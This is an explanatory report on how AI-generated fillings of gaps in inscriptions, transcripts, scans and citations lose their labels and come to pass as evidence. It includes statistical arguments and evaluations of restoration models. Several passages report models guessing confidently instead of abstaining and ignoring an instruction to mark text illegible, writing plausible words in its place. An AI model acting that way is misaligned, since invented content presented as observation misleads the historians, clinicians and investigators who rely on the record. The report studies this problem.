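# AI reconstructions in authoritative records and their effect on later evidence

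## What is an AI reconstruction, and how does it turn into evidence?

An AI reconstruction is content that an artificial intelligence model proposes for a part of a source that is missing, unreadable, inaudible or was never measured. Scholars made reconstructions long before they had such models. When a line has broken off, an epigrapher (a specialist in texts cut into stone, metal or pottery) looks at similar inscriptions, works out what the line probably contained and prints the proposed letters, by convention in square brackets. Models now do this kind of work much faster and on many more kinds of source. If a reconstruction is no longer marked as one, a reader can mistake a guess for part of the original and use it as evidence.

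This report covers four kinds of records in which AI models fill gaps. Models propose letters for broken or worn passages in inscriptions. Speech recognition software produces words for parts of a recording that were unclear or in which nobody spoke. A medical scanner can take fewer measurements than a full image needs, and a model supplies the rest. A language model completes a citation it has only partly learned, and the work it names may not exist.

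### Why the filling looks typical

A gap in a text can usually be filled in more than one way. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an Athenian inscription missing six letters. The paper's model, Ithaca, was trained on tens of thousands of Greek inscriptions and ranks up to twenty candidates for a gap by probability. It ranked the Greek word for "alliance" first, which was correct, followed by "assembly" and a word for a treaty between a state and a foreigner. The other two words are also common in Athenian political decrees, so any of the three would be plausible.

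When the surviving letters fit more than one reading, the model's prior determines which one it produces. A prior is an estimate, learned from other cases, of how likely each reading is before the particular source is examined. People and models both need one to fill a gap. But a prior favours what is common, so the output tends to look typical whether or not it is right, and an unusual name or a rare spelling needs stronger evidence from the source to be chosen.

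The prior is weakest where the facts follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the example of birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing about the language favours the correct one. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. They also asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title that was believable for a computer science thesis but incorrect. They argue that later training does not remove this guessing because most tests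 of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that making a restored image more lifelike can make it less reliable. Its simplest example uses a single number instead of a picture. The true value X comes from a bell curve with variance 1, and an instrument measures it with random noise of variance σ². Given the measurement, the true value still varies around the best estimate with variance σ²/(1+σ²). No method can remove that uncertainty, and a restorer that reports the best estimate makes errors of exactly that size. But best estimates bunch together more tightly than real values do, which shows up in a picture as blur. To make its output statistically indistinguishable from real values, the restorer has to add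 random variation of the same size, which doubles the variance of its error to 2σ²/(1+σ²). The paper proves that this factor of two is a general minimum. When uncertainty is measured by entropy power, a standard gauge of how widely a quantity spreads, perfect realism at least doubles the unavoidable uncertainty.

Researchers call the resulting errors hallucinations, but they define the term differently. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), which tested text recognition on microfilmed papers from Uruguay's military dictatorship, uses it for text that is linguistically plausible but has no visual evidence in the image or contradicts it. On this definition, taking a smudged "e" for a "c" is an ordinary misreading, while writing a fitting word where the image shows none is a hallucination. For records, lack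 of visual support is the more practical test, because the true text of a gap often can't be recovered. By this test, the same word can be a fair reconstruction when a model offers it as a proposal and a hallucination when it appears in text presented as a plain transcription.

The Uruguayan documents also show the prior's influence. Gardella and colleagues instructed vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Most of the models they show still wrote plausible words for a patch with no recoverable text, and different models wrote different words. If the image had determined the words, the models would have agreed. One system, Surya, often turned ambiguous Spanish words into English ones, which suggests that it had learned mainly from English.

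*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using Greek and Arabic pages typeset with scrambled letters, so that the print was legible but spelled nonsense. A system that relies on its prior rather than the page will tend to replace the nonsense with real words. At the heaviest scrambling, the median rise in character errors was between 10.6 and 42.5 percentage points for the five vision-language models, and between 2.5 and 6.1 points for two older recognisers. Part of that difference may arise because the vision-language models have trouble reading strange letter sequences. The researchers also measured how much each piece of Greek output depended on the image. Whole-word errors depended on it rather little in one model but quite heavily in another, so a plausible error is not always a guess from the prior.

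### Four steps from proposal to evidence

A wrong guess on one researcher's screen does little harm. It becomes dangerous in an authoritative record, a collection that people consult instead of the original source, such as a critical edition, a patient file or a citation index. Few users of such a record go back to the stone or the scanner's raw data; sparing them the trip is what the record is for. The guess gets from the screen to the status of evidence in four steps:

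1. A model proposes content for a gap.
2. Someone saves the proposal in a record.
3. The mark that identified it as a proposal, or the doubt that came with it, drops away.
4. A later reader or model uses it as an observation.

In an invented example, a gravestone on a Greek island preserves only the ending of a man's name, "-doros", with room for three Greek letters in front. Diodoros ("gift of Zeus"), Theodoros ("gift of god") and Isidoros ("gift of Isis") all fit. The man's name was Isidoros, but nobody alive knows that. A restoration model gives Diodoros a probability of 55%, Theodoros 30% and Isidoros 10%, and spreads the rest over rarer names. These odds are sensible for the region, even though the top candidate is wrong.

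A cataloguer enters Diodoros in the island's online database, with the three restored letters in square brackets and a note that a model proposed them at 55%. Some years later the database moves to new software. The import routine removes brackets so that searches will work, and the new system has no field for the note. Nobody has lied or, by ordinary standards, been careless, but the entry now reads Diodoros with no sign that a model proposed three of the letters.

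Then a historian counts personal names that include the name of the Egyptian goddess Isis, to find out when her worship reached the island. The stone should have been the earliest case, but it is counted as one more family that named a son after Zeus, because the database records the name as Diodoros. A developer also trains a new model on the database, which makes the model slightly more likely to restore the next broken name ending in "-doros" as Diodoros. A sceptic who asks the new model to check the old reading will probably get Diodoros again, and may mistake that for independent confirmation.

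The database is now contaminated, meaning that it contains a reconstruction that its users take for an observation. Even a correct guess contaminates it. If the man really had been a Diodoros, the historian would still have counted something nobody saw as an observation, though how much that matters depends partly on how often such guesses are right. The developer has treated the entry as ground truth, the name for data that counts as correct when someone tests a claim or trains or scores a model. Such data is not guaranteed to be accurate. For instance, when Assael and colleagues prepared Ithaca's corpus, they kept the supplements that epigraphers had proposed so that the model would have more text to learn from. Those supplements came from human experts, and the decision was reasonable, but it meant that the model's ground truth included conjectures.

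The best evidence for this chain outside invented examples concerns citations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a growing number of references in Google Scholar that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. Researchers also use Google Scholar to check whether a reference is real. Because developers train models on the same papers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues infer that future models will learn these entries, but they did not measure this. The evidence for scholarly editions is thinner. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that unsupported words can enter editions and search indexes as if they were faithful transcriptions, but they do not trace a case.

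### Forgery, copying errors and labelled synthetic data

Forgery requires an intent to deceive, and nobody in the gravestone example had one. Asking who stood to gain often helps historians expose a forgery, but it doesn't help here because neither the cataloguer nor the import routine gained anything from Diodoros.

Copying errors, like contamination, are unintentional, but they are usually less plausible. A scribe or an older recognition program confuses letters of similar shape, and the result is often not a word. In the Arabic books that Karamolegkou and colleagues studied, 44.5% of the vision-language models' misread words were real words, against 21.9% and 34.3% for the two older programs. The gap was smaller in Greek, at 27.2% against 17.1% and 21.2%. The difference is one of degree, since about a third of one older program's Arabic misreadings would also have passed a spelling check.

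Some of the changes are subtler than a wrong word. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compares a vision-language model with a dedicated text recogniser on eighteenth-century English books. The vision-language model got fewer characters wrong (0.60% against 1.05%), but it also regularised some old spellings, which may erase forms that historians of the language want to study. Models can also make the opposite error. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) discusses "over-historicization", in which a model inserts characters that look suitably old but are wrong. It cites a study of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Russian manuscripts in which anachronistic insertions figured in 59% of GPT-4o's errors.

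Labelled synthetic data is material that its users know is artificial. *Deep Aramaic* argues for using artificial inscriptions to train models for scripts with few surviving examples, and it criticises earlier efforts for leaving out damage and wear to the stone. Labelled invention can also be a scholarly method. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) proposes using language models to help imagine the lives of people missing from archives, following a practice in African American studies that uses speculative storytelling for the same purpose. The models would offer several possibilities that fit the surviving evidence, without presenting any one of them as the truth. None of this material contaminates the evidence while it stays labelled, but an artificial inscription that lost its label and entered a database of real ones would do the same damage as the name on the gravestone.

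### Why plausible errors pass unnoticed

Readers catch errors mostly because something looks odd. They would check "Diqdoros" against a photograph of the stone but have no reason to check "Diodoros". Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced one person's name with another's and one country with another, mostly where the image was clearly legible, and that the sentences still read smoothly. Some models also added names to lists of people, which is alarming in an archive that investigators use to identify victims of state violence.

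The usual accuracy scores do not reveal this either, because they are based on the number of wrong letters, and a wrong surname adds only a few. The best vision-language model in the Uruguayan test had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional program. Anyone choosing by that score would pick the vision-language model, which would be the right choice for many purposes.

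Expert readers are not a dependable safeguard. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), two experts judged whether passages of Victorian prose were genuine or generated by a model. One accepted 40% of the generated passages as genuine, including one with stray asterisks left by the model, which the expert called "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian." The other expert spotted every generated passage, but both rejected between 40% and 50% of the genuine ones. Although two readers are a very small sample, the result suggests that telling people to be more suspicious would lead them to reject a good deal of real evidence.

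A reconstruction can be hard to replace even when experts know it is out of date. The magazine Sapiens gives the example of Cheddar Man, a prehistoric skeleton from England whose face researchers have reconstructed with the help of DNA. Sapiens calls such images "sticky" because new data do not easily displace them, and notes that they then enter the datasets used to train image generators.

### Why people use reconstructions anyway

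Many reconstructions are right, and even a wrong one can point a specialist to the right answer. When Assael and colleagues hid up to ten letters of intact text and asked two historians to restore them, the historians were right 25% of the time. The model Ithaca was right 62% of the time on its own, and historians who could see its twenty best suggestions were right 72% of the time. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), Ithaca's successor for Latin, Aeneas, has the correct restoration among its first twenty suggestions 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten letters, and 58% of the time when the length of the gap is unknown. In a study with 23 historians, they did best when they had both the model's predictions and a list of similar inscriptions to compare them with. Unlike the historian counting Isis names, these historians knew that the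 proposals came from a model and had other material to weigh them against.

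## How much can a reconstruction tell someone who relies on it later?

A historian who knows that a model proposed a reading still has to decide how much weight to give it. If the historian has already studied both the stone and its parallels (similar inscriptions that suggest how the text probably ran), the answer is often none at all. The argument has four steps:

1. A model computes its reconstruction from the surviving part of the source and from its training data, sometimes using random numbers to choose between candidates.
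2. Random numbers carry no information about the lost part.
3. The reconstruction therefore holds no information about the lost part beyond what the surviving source and the training data already held.
4. Someone who has weighed those two, and then treats the reconstruction as a further witness, counts the same evidence twice.

Step 3 is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let X be the lost text, D everything the model had to work with (the surviving source and the training data) and Z the reconstruction. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when the two are unrelated and never negative. If Z depends on X only through D, then

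I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that Z can't hold more information about X than D does. The information that D and Z together hold about X equals both I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) and I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z), where the bar means "given". Z adds nothing for someone who has D, so I(X;Z|D) is zero and I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z). The subtracted term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;D).

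A model can still produce a lot of new detail, such as a full name, a father's name and a date. But *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that information arising partway through a chain is irrelevant to whatever came earlier, so a longer restoration contains no more information about the stone than a short one.

The theorem limits how much a reconstruction can tell someone, but that limit can be high. If the training data include a transcription that a traveller made before the stone broke, the model may be able to reproduce the inscription exactly. An outside signal S, such as a new photograph or a matching fragment, also raises the limit. Li and colleagues show that it becomes I(X;D) + I(X;S|D), where the second term is the information that S adds.

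### Counting the parallels twice

Suppose only two readings, A and B, fit a gap, and the parallels favour A by 4 to 1. A historian who knows the parallels should be 80% confident in A. A model trained on the same parallels restores A. If the historian treats this as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the historian's confidence to 94%.

The historian's confidence in A should have stayed at 80%. Evidence strengthens a case only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different, and this model would have restored A whichever reading the mason cut. Over 100 gaps of this kind, the historian would expect about six wrong readings but get about twenty. If a printed edition adopts the model's reading and a database copies the edition, someone who counts both as independent evidence gets odds of 64 to 1, or more than 98%, even though the only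 evidence is still the original parallels.

### Filling a whole collection

Suppose a collection has 100 stones, each of which once carried either A or B. Sixty are intact, and 48 of those (80%) read A. A model trained on the intact stones gives A the higher probability for every one of the 40 damaged stones, so it restores A each time, and the database now shows A on 88 stones.

Each restoration was a reasonable guess, but the total is wrong. If the damaged stones resembled the intact ones, about 32 of them would have read A, and the correct figure would be 80%. If only half of the damaged stones read A, the correct figure would be 68%. In that case, the 88% contains two errors. Giving every gap the most likely reading adds eight percentage points, and assuming that the damaged stones were like the intact ones adds twelve.

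Statisticians know the first error well from imputation, their long-standing practice of filling gaps in surveys and medical data. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, simulated data in which half the values of one variable were missing and the other variables predicted it only weakly. By design, 10% of the true values lay above a cut-off. After each gap was filled with the best estimate, only 5.4% lay above it, or 3.9% when gaps were more common at high values of one predictor. The correlation with that predictor rose from 0.48 to 0.60, because the filled-in values followed the expected pattern too closely.

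Adding random noise of the right size to each estimate brought the figures back to 10.1% and 0.48. It also doubled the average squared error of the individual values, the same increase that Cohen and colleagues found for making a restored image lifelike. The best estimate is therefore better for someone who needs to know one missing value, while the noisier values are better for counting rare cases across the collection. With strong predictors, the choice mattered much less, and the best estimates still left about 9% of values above the cut-off.

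Filling gaps with best guesses can give a less accurate estimate than leaving the gaps out. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (Näf, 2026) includes an example in which the true value was 0.100. The intact data alone gave an estimate of 0.106, and two methods that predict each missing value gave estimates further from the truth. Näf designed the example to be difficult, but both methods are widely used.

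A filled-in record can also hide a relationship that the model left out. In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) simulated an outcome that depended equally on ten factors and trained a model on nine of them. The model predicted the outcome well, but when they analysed its predictions as if they were real outcomes, the omitted factor seemed to have almost no effect. Similarly, a model that restores names without regard to where a stone was found will tend to weaken any real link between names and places in the restored record, and a later historian could want to study that link.

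### Several fillings instead of one

In 1977 the US Census Bureau was filling each missing income in a household survey with one value, a method called single imputation. Fritz Scheuren, who was working on the data, noticed that nobody could properly calculate the uncertainty of the results. According to *2.1 Historic overview* in van Buuren's online textbook, Scheuren asked the statistician Donald Rubin for advice, and Rubin proposed making several complete versions of the data, each with different plausible values in the gaps, which is called multiple imputation.

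With the stones, an analyst would first draw a plausible share of A at random, say 77%, because the 60 intact stones don't settle the true share exactly. The analyst would then restore each damaged stone at random, with a 77% chance of A, which gives one complete version of the collection. Repeating both steps might give five versions, in which 76, 79, 80, 81 and 84 stones read A. Any single version would look like solid data, and a reader could see how much of it is guesswork only from the spread between versions.

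The textbook's chapter *2.3 Why and when multiple imputation works* gives the formula for combining the versions:

T = Ū + (1 + 1/m)B

Here m is the number of versions. Ū is the average of the variances that an analyst would calculate by treating each version as real data, B is the variance between the versions' results, and T is the total. If the 100 stones are a random sample of all those that masons once cut, Ū is about 15.9 and B is 8.5, in squared percentage points. T is then 15.9 + 1.2 × 8.5 = 26.1, and its square root, the standard error, is 5.1 points. The 60 intact stones alone give 5.2 points. The two figures should be close, since nobody has read more than 60 stones. (The method earns its keep when the damaged stones preserve something useful, such as a date or a few letters.)

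The database with A in every gap gives a standard error of only 3.2 points. A user who trusted that database would report that the true share lies between about 82% and 94%, a range that excludes both 80% and 68%.

In *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years* (1996), Rubin explained that multiple imputation was meant for public databases whose makers and users are different people, and whose users know little about why data are missing. This is true of most authoritative records. But the method can be less reliable when users ask questions the makers did not foresee. In the 1990s one critic produced cases where it systematically understated the true covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng pointed out that the models used to fill in the missing data in those cases left out relationships the later analysis needed.

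The more serious difficulty is why the gaps exist. The usual form of multiple imputation assumes that data are "missing at random", meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on observed data. Suppose that B was more common on limestone, which weathers faster than marble. If the catalogue records the material, the analyst can fill limestone gaps from intact limestone, and the assumption may hold. But suppose that B honoured an emperor whose enemies later chiselled his name away. Then the lost reading itself caused the damage, and fifty versions drawn from the intact stones would all have too many As. An analyst can handle this only by modelling the chiselling, which requires knowledge from outside the collection.

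In *Inference with Imputed Data*, Manski (2022) objects that researchers seldom have good reason to believe the assumption and can't test it with the data they have. Manski proposes reporting every answer that the gaps allow. The true share lies between 48%, if none of the 40 damaged stones read A, and 88%, if all of them did. The filled-in database had put it at the top of this range. If someone needs a single number without assumptions, Manski suggests the midpoint, because it limits the worst possible error. Here that is 68%, which is also the share if half the damaged stones read A.

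A range 40 points wide will disappoint most users, but nothing narrower is justified when nobody knows why the stones broke. Users would learn more from checking a few of the damaged stones than from either method. Suppose a new imaging technique recovers the text of ten of them, picked at random, and five read A. The model had restored A on all ten, so half of its restorations are probably wrong, and subtracting 20 points from 88% gives 68%. With only ten stones checked, the estimate is still uncertain by several points, but it is no longer biased towards A. Salerno and colleagues review refined versions of this correction that stay valid even when the model's predictions are poor. All of these versions require a record that still shows which readings came from the model.

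### When the model knows more than the reader

One objection is that few readers know all the parallels. Ithaca was trained on more inscriptions than most historians could remember, and historians restored texts far more accurately when they saw its suggestions. So a reconstruction can probably tell readers something they didn't already know.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the theorem can mislead here. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already have drawn every conclusion the data allow. For such an observer, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since everything it knows about its games follows from their rules. Real observers have limited computing power, so computation can bring out structure they could not have found alone.

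A model's reading can count as an expert's opinion. A reader who knows no parallels and starts from even odds should move to 80% on learning that a model with a good record gives reading A odds of 4 to 1. The reader shouldn't count that opinion again when it appears in a second database, or when a colleague cites the parallels from which the model learned. A reader who already knew half the parallels should move part of the way, though it's hard to judge how far without seeing which ones the model used. This is a good reason to show similar inscriptions next to a suggestion, as Aeneas does. The opinion's value also depends on the model's record on similar gaps, which raises the separate problem of whether its stated confidence is reliable.

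### Gaps that are not accidents

Another objection, from scholars of slavery and its aftermath, is that leaving a gap empty is not neutral, because the people who built the archives decided whose lives to record. If the missing cases differ from the surviving ones, refusing to guess about them also biases the picture. In the example of the stones, a cautious historian who ignored the damaged ones would report 80% when the truth might be 68%.

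In 2008 Saidiya Hartman proposed critical fabulation as a response. The writer tells speculative stories about people whom the archive of Atlantic slavery barely mentions or leaves out, keeping to what is known of their circumstances and not presenting the stories as fact. The method is slow because the writer has to read many records closely to stay faithful to them. *Critical Confabulation* argues that language models could speed it up by finding gaps in large archives and proposing ways to fill them. The paper's case for several versions of each missing event resembles Rubin's. Incompatible versions keep readers from mistaking any one of them for a finding, as they soon would with a single story.

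The paper tested whether models can do this. The researchers took 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing, much of it unpublished, and drew up a timeline for each. They then hid one event at a time and asked models to supply it. GPT-5-chat did best, with 59.7% of events close enough to the original to count as a match, and most models stayed below 50%. Models did best on a person's roles and positions (44.8% on average) and worst on thoughts and opinions (24.9%), which may be what a biographer most wants to recover.

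These scores give limited support to the proposal. The main test scored a single answer for each gap, so it did not measure whether several answers would usually include the true one. Everyone in the test also had enough surviving documents for a timeline, unlike the people whom archives left out altogether. A model that learned from surviving records will tend to fill gaps with the kind of life those records describe, just as the model in the example restored A on every damaged stone. Hartman's method avoids this by reading the records against the intentions of the people who kept them. A model would need some equivalent, such as instructions from a historian who knows how the omissions came about.

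### Why many records may be only one witness

When one model fills the gaps in many records, its errors tend to favor the same reading. If half of the 40 damaged stones read B, the model made 20 mistakes, all of them turning a B into an A. Careless copyists would also have made mistakes, but some would have written B for A, so the errors would have partly cancelled out. A larger collection doesn't correct the bias. With 10,000 stones in the same proportions, the share would still be 88%, but the standard error would shrink to about a third of a point, making the wrong figure look more certain.

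Using several models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts k correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

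Other tests had similar results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so models may not become more independent as they improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered 98.4% of the questions correctly. The hidden events in *Critical Confabulation* are closer to broken inscriptions than exam questions are, and at least 15 of the 19 models tested missed the same 38.5% of events.

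Choosing models from different developers is the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it made little difference. They start from a formula for how often two models err together. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another set of tests the share rose slightly.

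The formula also shows how much a second model's agreement adds in the two-reading case. Suppose that each model is right 80% of the time and both restore A. If their errors were independent, A would be right 94% of the time, the figure the overconfident historian reached. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, A would be right 87% of the time, and if the second model always repeated the first one's errors, A would be right 80% of the time. A historian who wants independent evidence would do better to look for another copy of the inscription.

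## What happens when a model restores a damaged inscription?

Few damaged inscriptions have a second copy, so editors usually restore missing text from the surviving letters and from parallels in other texts. The AI models Ithaca, for Greek, and Aeneas, for Latin, can help, but the tests that show this are easier than restoring real damage. Long before such models existed, historians could come to accept a plausible restoration as fact.

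### From surviving letters to a ranked list

Assael and colleagues trained Ithaca by hiding up to half of a transcribed inscription, having the model predict the hidden letters and adjusting it towards the right answer. To restore a gap, the finished model goes through five steps:

1. The user types the surviving text, with a hyphen for each missing letter.
2. The model converts each position into numbers that encode the letter, the word it belongs to and its place in the text. Rare and broken words share one "unknown" symbol, but their surviving letters still count.
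3. Eight layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, pass information between positions. A general's title in one line can change the odds for a letter several lines away.
4. For each hyphen, the model estimates how probable each letter of the alphabet is.
5. The model fills in the letter it is surest of, then the next surest, and so on, keeping up to 100 candidate fillings in play. The user sees the best twenty.

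Ithaca works from a transcription, not the stone itself, so an editor has already decided what the surviving marks are. Editors print a dot under a letter they can't read securely. *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov et al., 2026) points out that Ithaca drops the dot and treats the letter as certain, so a restoration may be based partly on an editor's guesses.

Aeneas takes both photographs and text, but Google DeepMind explains that it uses the photographs only to work out which province an inscription came from. It proposes letters for a gap from the text alone. Technology Magazine's *Meet Aeneas, Google DeepMind's AI For Decoding Ancient Texts* reports that only 5% of its 176,861 training inscriptions had images.

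The more important addition in Aeneas is a search for parallels. Aeneas represents each inscription as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its wording, date and origin, and searches for inscriptions with similar numbers. An ordinary database search finds only exact matches, so it can miss a close parallel that uses different words.

Aeneas can also fill a gap of unknown length, which Ithaca was not built to do. Where Greek masons cut letters on a regular grid, an editor can count the missing ones. But this doesn't work when the edge of the stone is broken, and on papyrus a scribe could squeeze ten letters into a space that looks big enough for four. Apollo Restore, a model from Mistral AI and the Austrian Academy of Sciences, fills such gaps by reading the text on both sides and generating text until it produces an end marker. Another Greek model, which Cullhed and Thörn Cleland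 (2026) describe in *Stoicheia*, learned to fill gaps that contain more slots than letters by marking the spare slots as empty.

### What the accuracy tests measured

The original text of a real gap is unknown, so Assael and colleagues tested Ithaca on letters they had hidden from intact text. Its first suggestion was right 62% of the time, and the correct answer was among its top twenty suggestions 78% of the time. Historians who saw that list were right 72% of the time, so they often recognised the right answer when the model had not ranked it first.

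The 25% that historians scored without help is a weak measure of what specialists can do. The historians were two graduate students with seven years of training, who restored about 50 passages in two hours. They could search the training inscriptions for parallels, but they had only about two and a half minutes for each text. Assael and colleagues wanted to measure how hard the task was and whether a model could help, and they warn against reading the result as a contest between historians and machines.

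Twenty-three historians who regularly work with inscriptions tried Aeneas. They restored, dated and placed texts from a set of 60, first on their own and then with the model's help. According to *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (2025), the paper that introduced Aeneas, the model's parallels were useful starting points in 90% of cases and raised the historians' confidence by 44%. Historians with Aeneas did better than either the historians or the model alone at restoring texts and identifying where they came from, but not at dating them. Ammon News' *Meet Aeneas, Google DeepMind's AI For Decoding Ancient Texts* puts the historians' unaided dating error at about 31 years, against 13 for the model.

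The gain in accuracy matters more than the gain in confidence. A historian who is more confident in a restoration is more likely to print it, which helps only if the restoration is also more likely to be right. In this study, accuracy and confidence both rose, but the researchers tested them on texts whose correct restorations they already knew.

General-purpose chatbots have not made these specialised models redundant. *Ithaca Revisited* (Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues, 2026) compared Ithaca with OpenAI's GPT-5, which received relevant example inscriptions with each question, and Ithaca did substantially better. In a similar comparison by McGovern and colleagues on 200 gaps in Greek papyri, Apollo Restore's first answer was right 45% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10% for GPT-5.1. Newer general models may do better, but someone who pastes a broken text into a chatbot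 shouldn't expect the accuracy of the specialised models.

### Hidden letters are easier than lost ones

The main weakness of these tests, as Cullhed and Thörn Cleland write, is that "artificial gaps are not real damage." Researchers hide letters in text that survived, and much of that text is formulaic, such as the standard opening of a decree. A historian more often needs help with a name, a sum of money or an event that no other text mentions.

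A model's overall score can hide how much worse it does on names and numbers than on formulas. Ithaca scored 62%. A model would get the same score if 70% of the hidden passages were formulas, which it restored correctly 80% of the time, and 30% were names and numbers, which it restored correctly 20% of the time. This breakdown is invented, but it shows that Ithaca could have scored 62% while doing poorly on the passages that matter most to a historian.

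Tests on less familiar texts suggest that the concern is justified. In *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri*, Cullhed (2024) found that Ithaca's accuracy fell from 60.9% on older inscriptions to 46.5% on six that scholars had recently edited. Two of the six were in verse, and another was a worshipper's confession of offences against a god. The accuracy of Cullhed's own model fell by a similar amount, and Cullhed concluded that these texts were simply harder. Six inscriptions are a small sample, and the 4,111 test gaps cut from them are not independent, because a model that does well on one inscription will fill many of the gaps in it correctly.

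When Cullhed and Thörn Cleland repeated the comparison in 2026 with slightly different scoring, Ithaca got 48% right on the six new inscriptions, the Greek version of Aeneas 53% and their own model, Stoicheia, 64%. On Ithaca's original test inscriptions the figures were 63%, 64% and 75%. The newer models are more accurate than Ithaca, but they also do worse on unfamiliar texts.

Gap length also makes a large difference. McGovern and colleagues found that about 69% of the gaps in their test data were only one to three letters long, which experts can usually fill without help. They criticize earlier tests for rewarding models for these easy cases. This criticism is only partly fair to Assael and colleagues, whose test gave equal weight to every length from one to ten letters but included no longer gaps. When McGovern and colleagues gave equal weight to every length up to twenty letters, Apollo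 Restore's first answer on everyday papyri, such as letters and receipts, was right 43% of the time, compared with 60% for gaps of up to ten letters. Without information about the gap's length, it was right 33% of the time.

Ithaca did even worse on McGovern and colleagues' test on stone inscriptions, where the correct answer was among its top twenty suggestions only 24% of the time, even though it was given the length of each gap. To make sure that no model had been trained on the answers, they had excluded every inscription that shared a run of 25 letters with the collection that Ithaca's training texts came from. This probably also removed many formulaic texts, which Ithaca restores best.

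Real inscriptions often have several gaps. Apollo Restore fills them from left to right and treats each filling as part of the text when it moves on to the next gap. An early mistake can therefore lead to others that are consistent with it.

### Do experts accept the results?

McGovern and colleagues also tested their model on real gaps that editors had already restored. Its first suggestion matched the editor's 63% of the time on everyday papyri and 48% of the time on inscriptions, compared with 19% for Ithaca on inscriptions. The model's restorations often match a specialist's, but this doesn't show that they are correct, since both rely on the same parallels. The test also leaves out every gap that editors thought too uncertain to fill.

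Where the model and the editor disagreed, McGovern and colleagues showed experts both readings without saying which was which. For everyday papyri, the experts preferred the editor's reading in 55% of these cases and the model's in 16%, and rated them equal in 21%. The paper's headline figure, that the model was at least as good as human editors 77% of the time, comes mostly from the 63% of cases in which the model and the editor agreed. But experts did sometimes prefer the model's reading, so it would be wrong to treat every departure from a printed edition as an error.

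The model helped most when experts had missed something. One text was a tax receipt signed by Germanos, whose name was lost at the start of the text but survived in the signature. Three of the four experts who worked without the model failed to restore the name. Both experts who had the model's suggestions got it right. Once they had seen the name, they could check it against the rest of the receipt.

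Other suggestions reflect the model's prior. Experts on inscriptions noticed that it favoured words more typical of papyri. It restored a name beginning "Am-" and ending "-ades" as Ammoniades, and it took a word for street paving to mean bedding. An editor who knows what kind of object the text comes from can correct these suggestions, but someone who later finds Ammoniades in a list of names won't have that information.

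### The dispute over Aeneas

In *The emperor's new clothes* (2025), a blogger objects to the Aeneas paper's use of an altar from Mainz as a showcase. The altar is undamaged, and the consuls named in its text date it to AD 211. Aeneas dated it to 214. To test restoration, the researchers removed the words *loci pro* ("of this place" and "for") from a dedication to the guardian spirit of this place for the dedicator's safety. Aeneas's first suggestion left out *loci*, but its second was correct.

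The blogger is too hard on the choice of an undamaged stone, since an answer can be checked only against an intact text. The complaint that the restoration was too easy is stronger. In a large database of Latin inscriptions, *pro* comes before *salute* ("safety") in 2,920 of 2,976 cases, so a student could have restored that word by searching the database. The blogger adds that the same search would have found the parallel that most struck the researchers, another altar from Mainz with nearly the same wording. This example therefore doesn't show that Aeneas can do anything new, though the study with 23 historians is better evidence that it helps.

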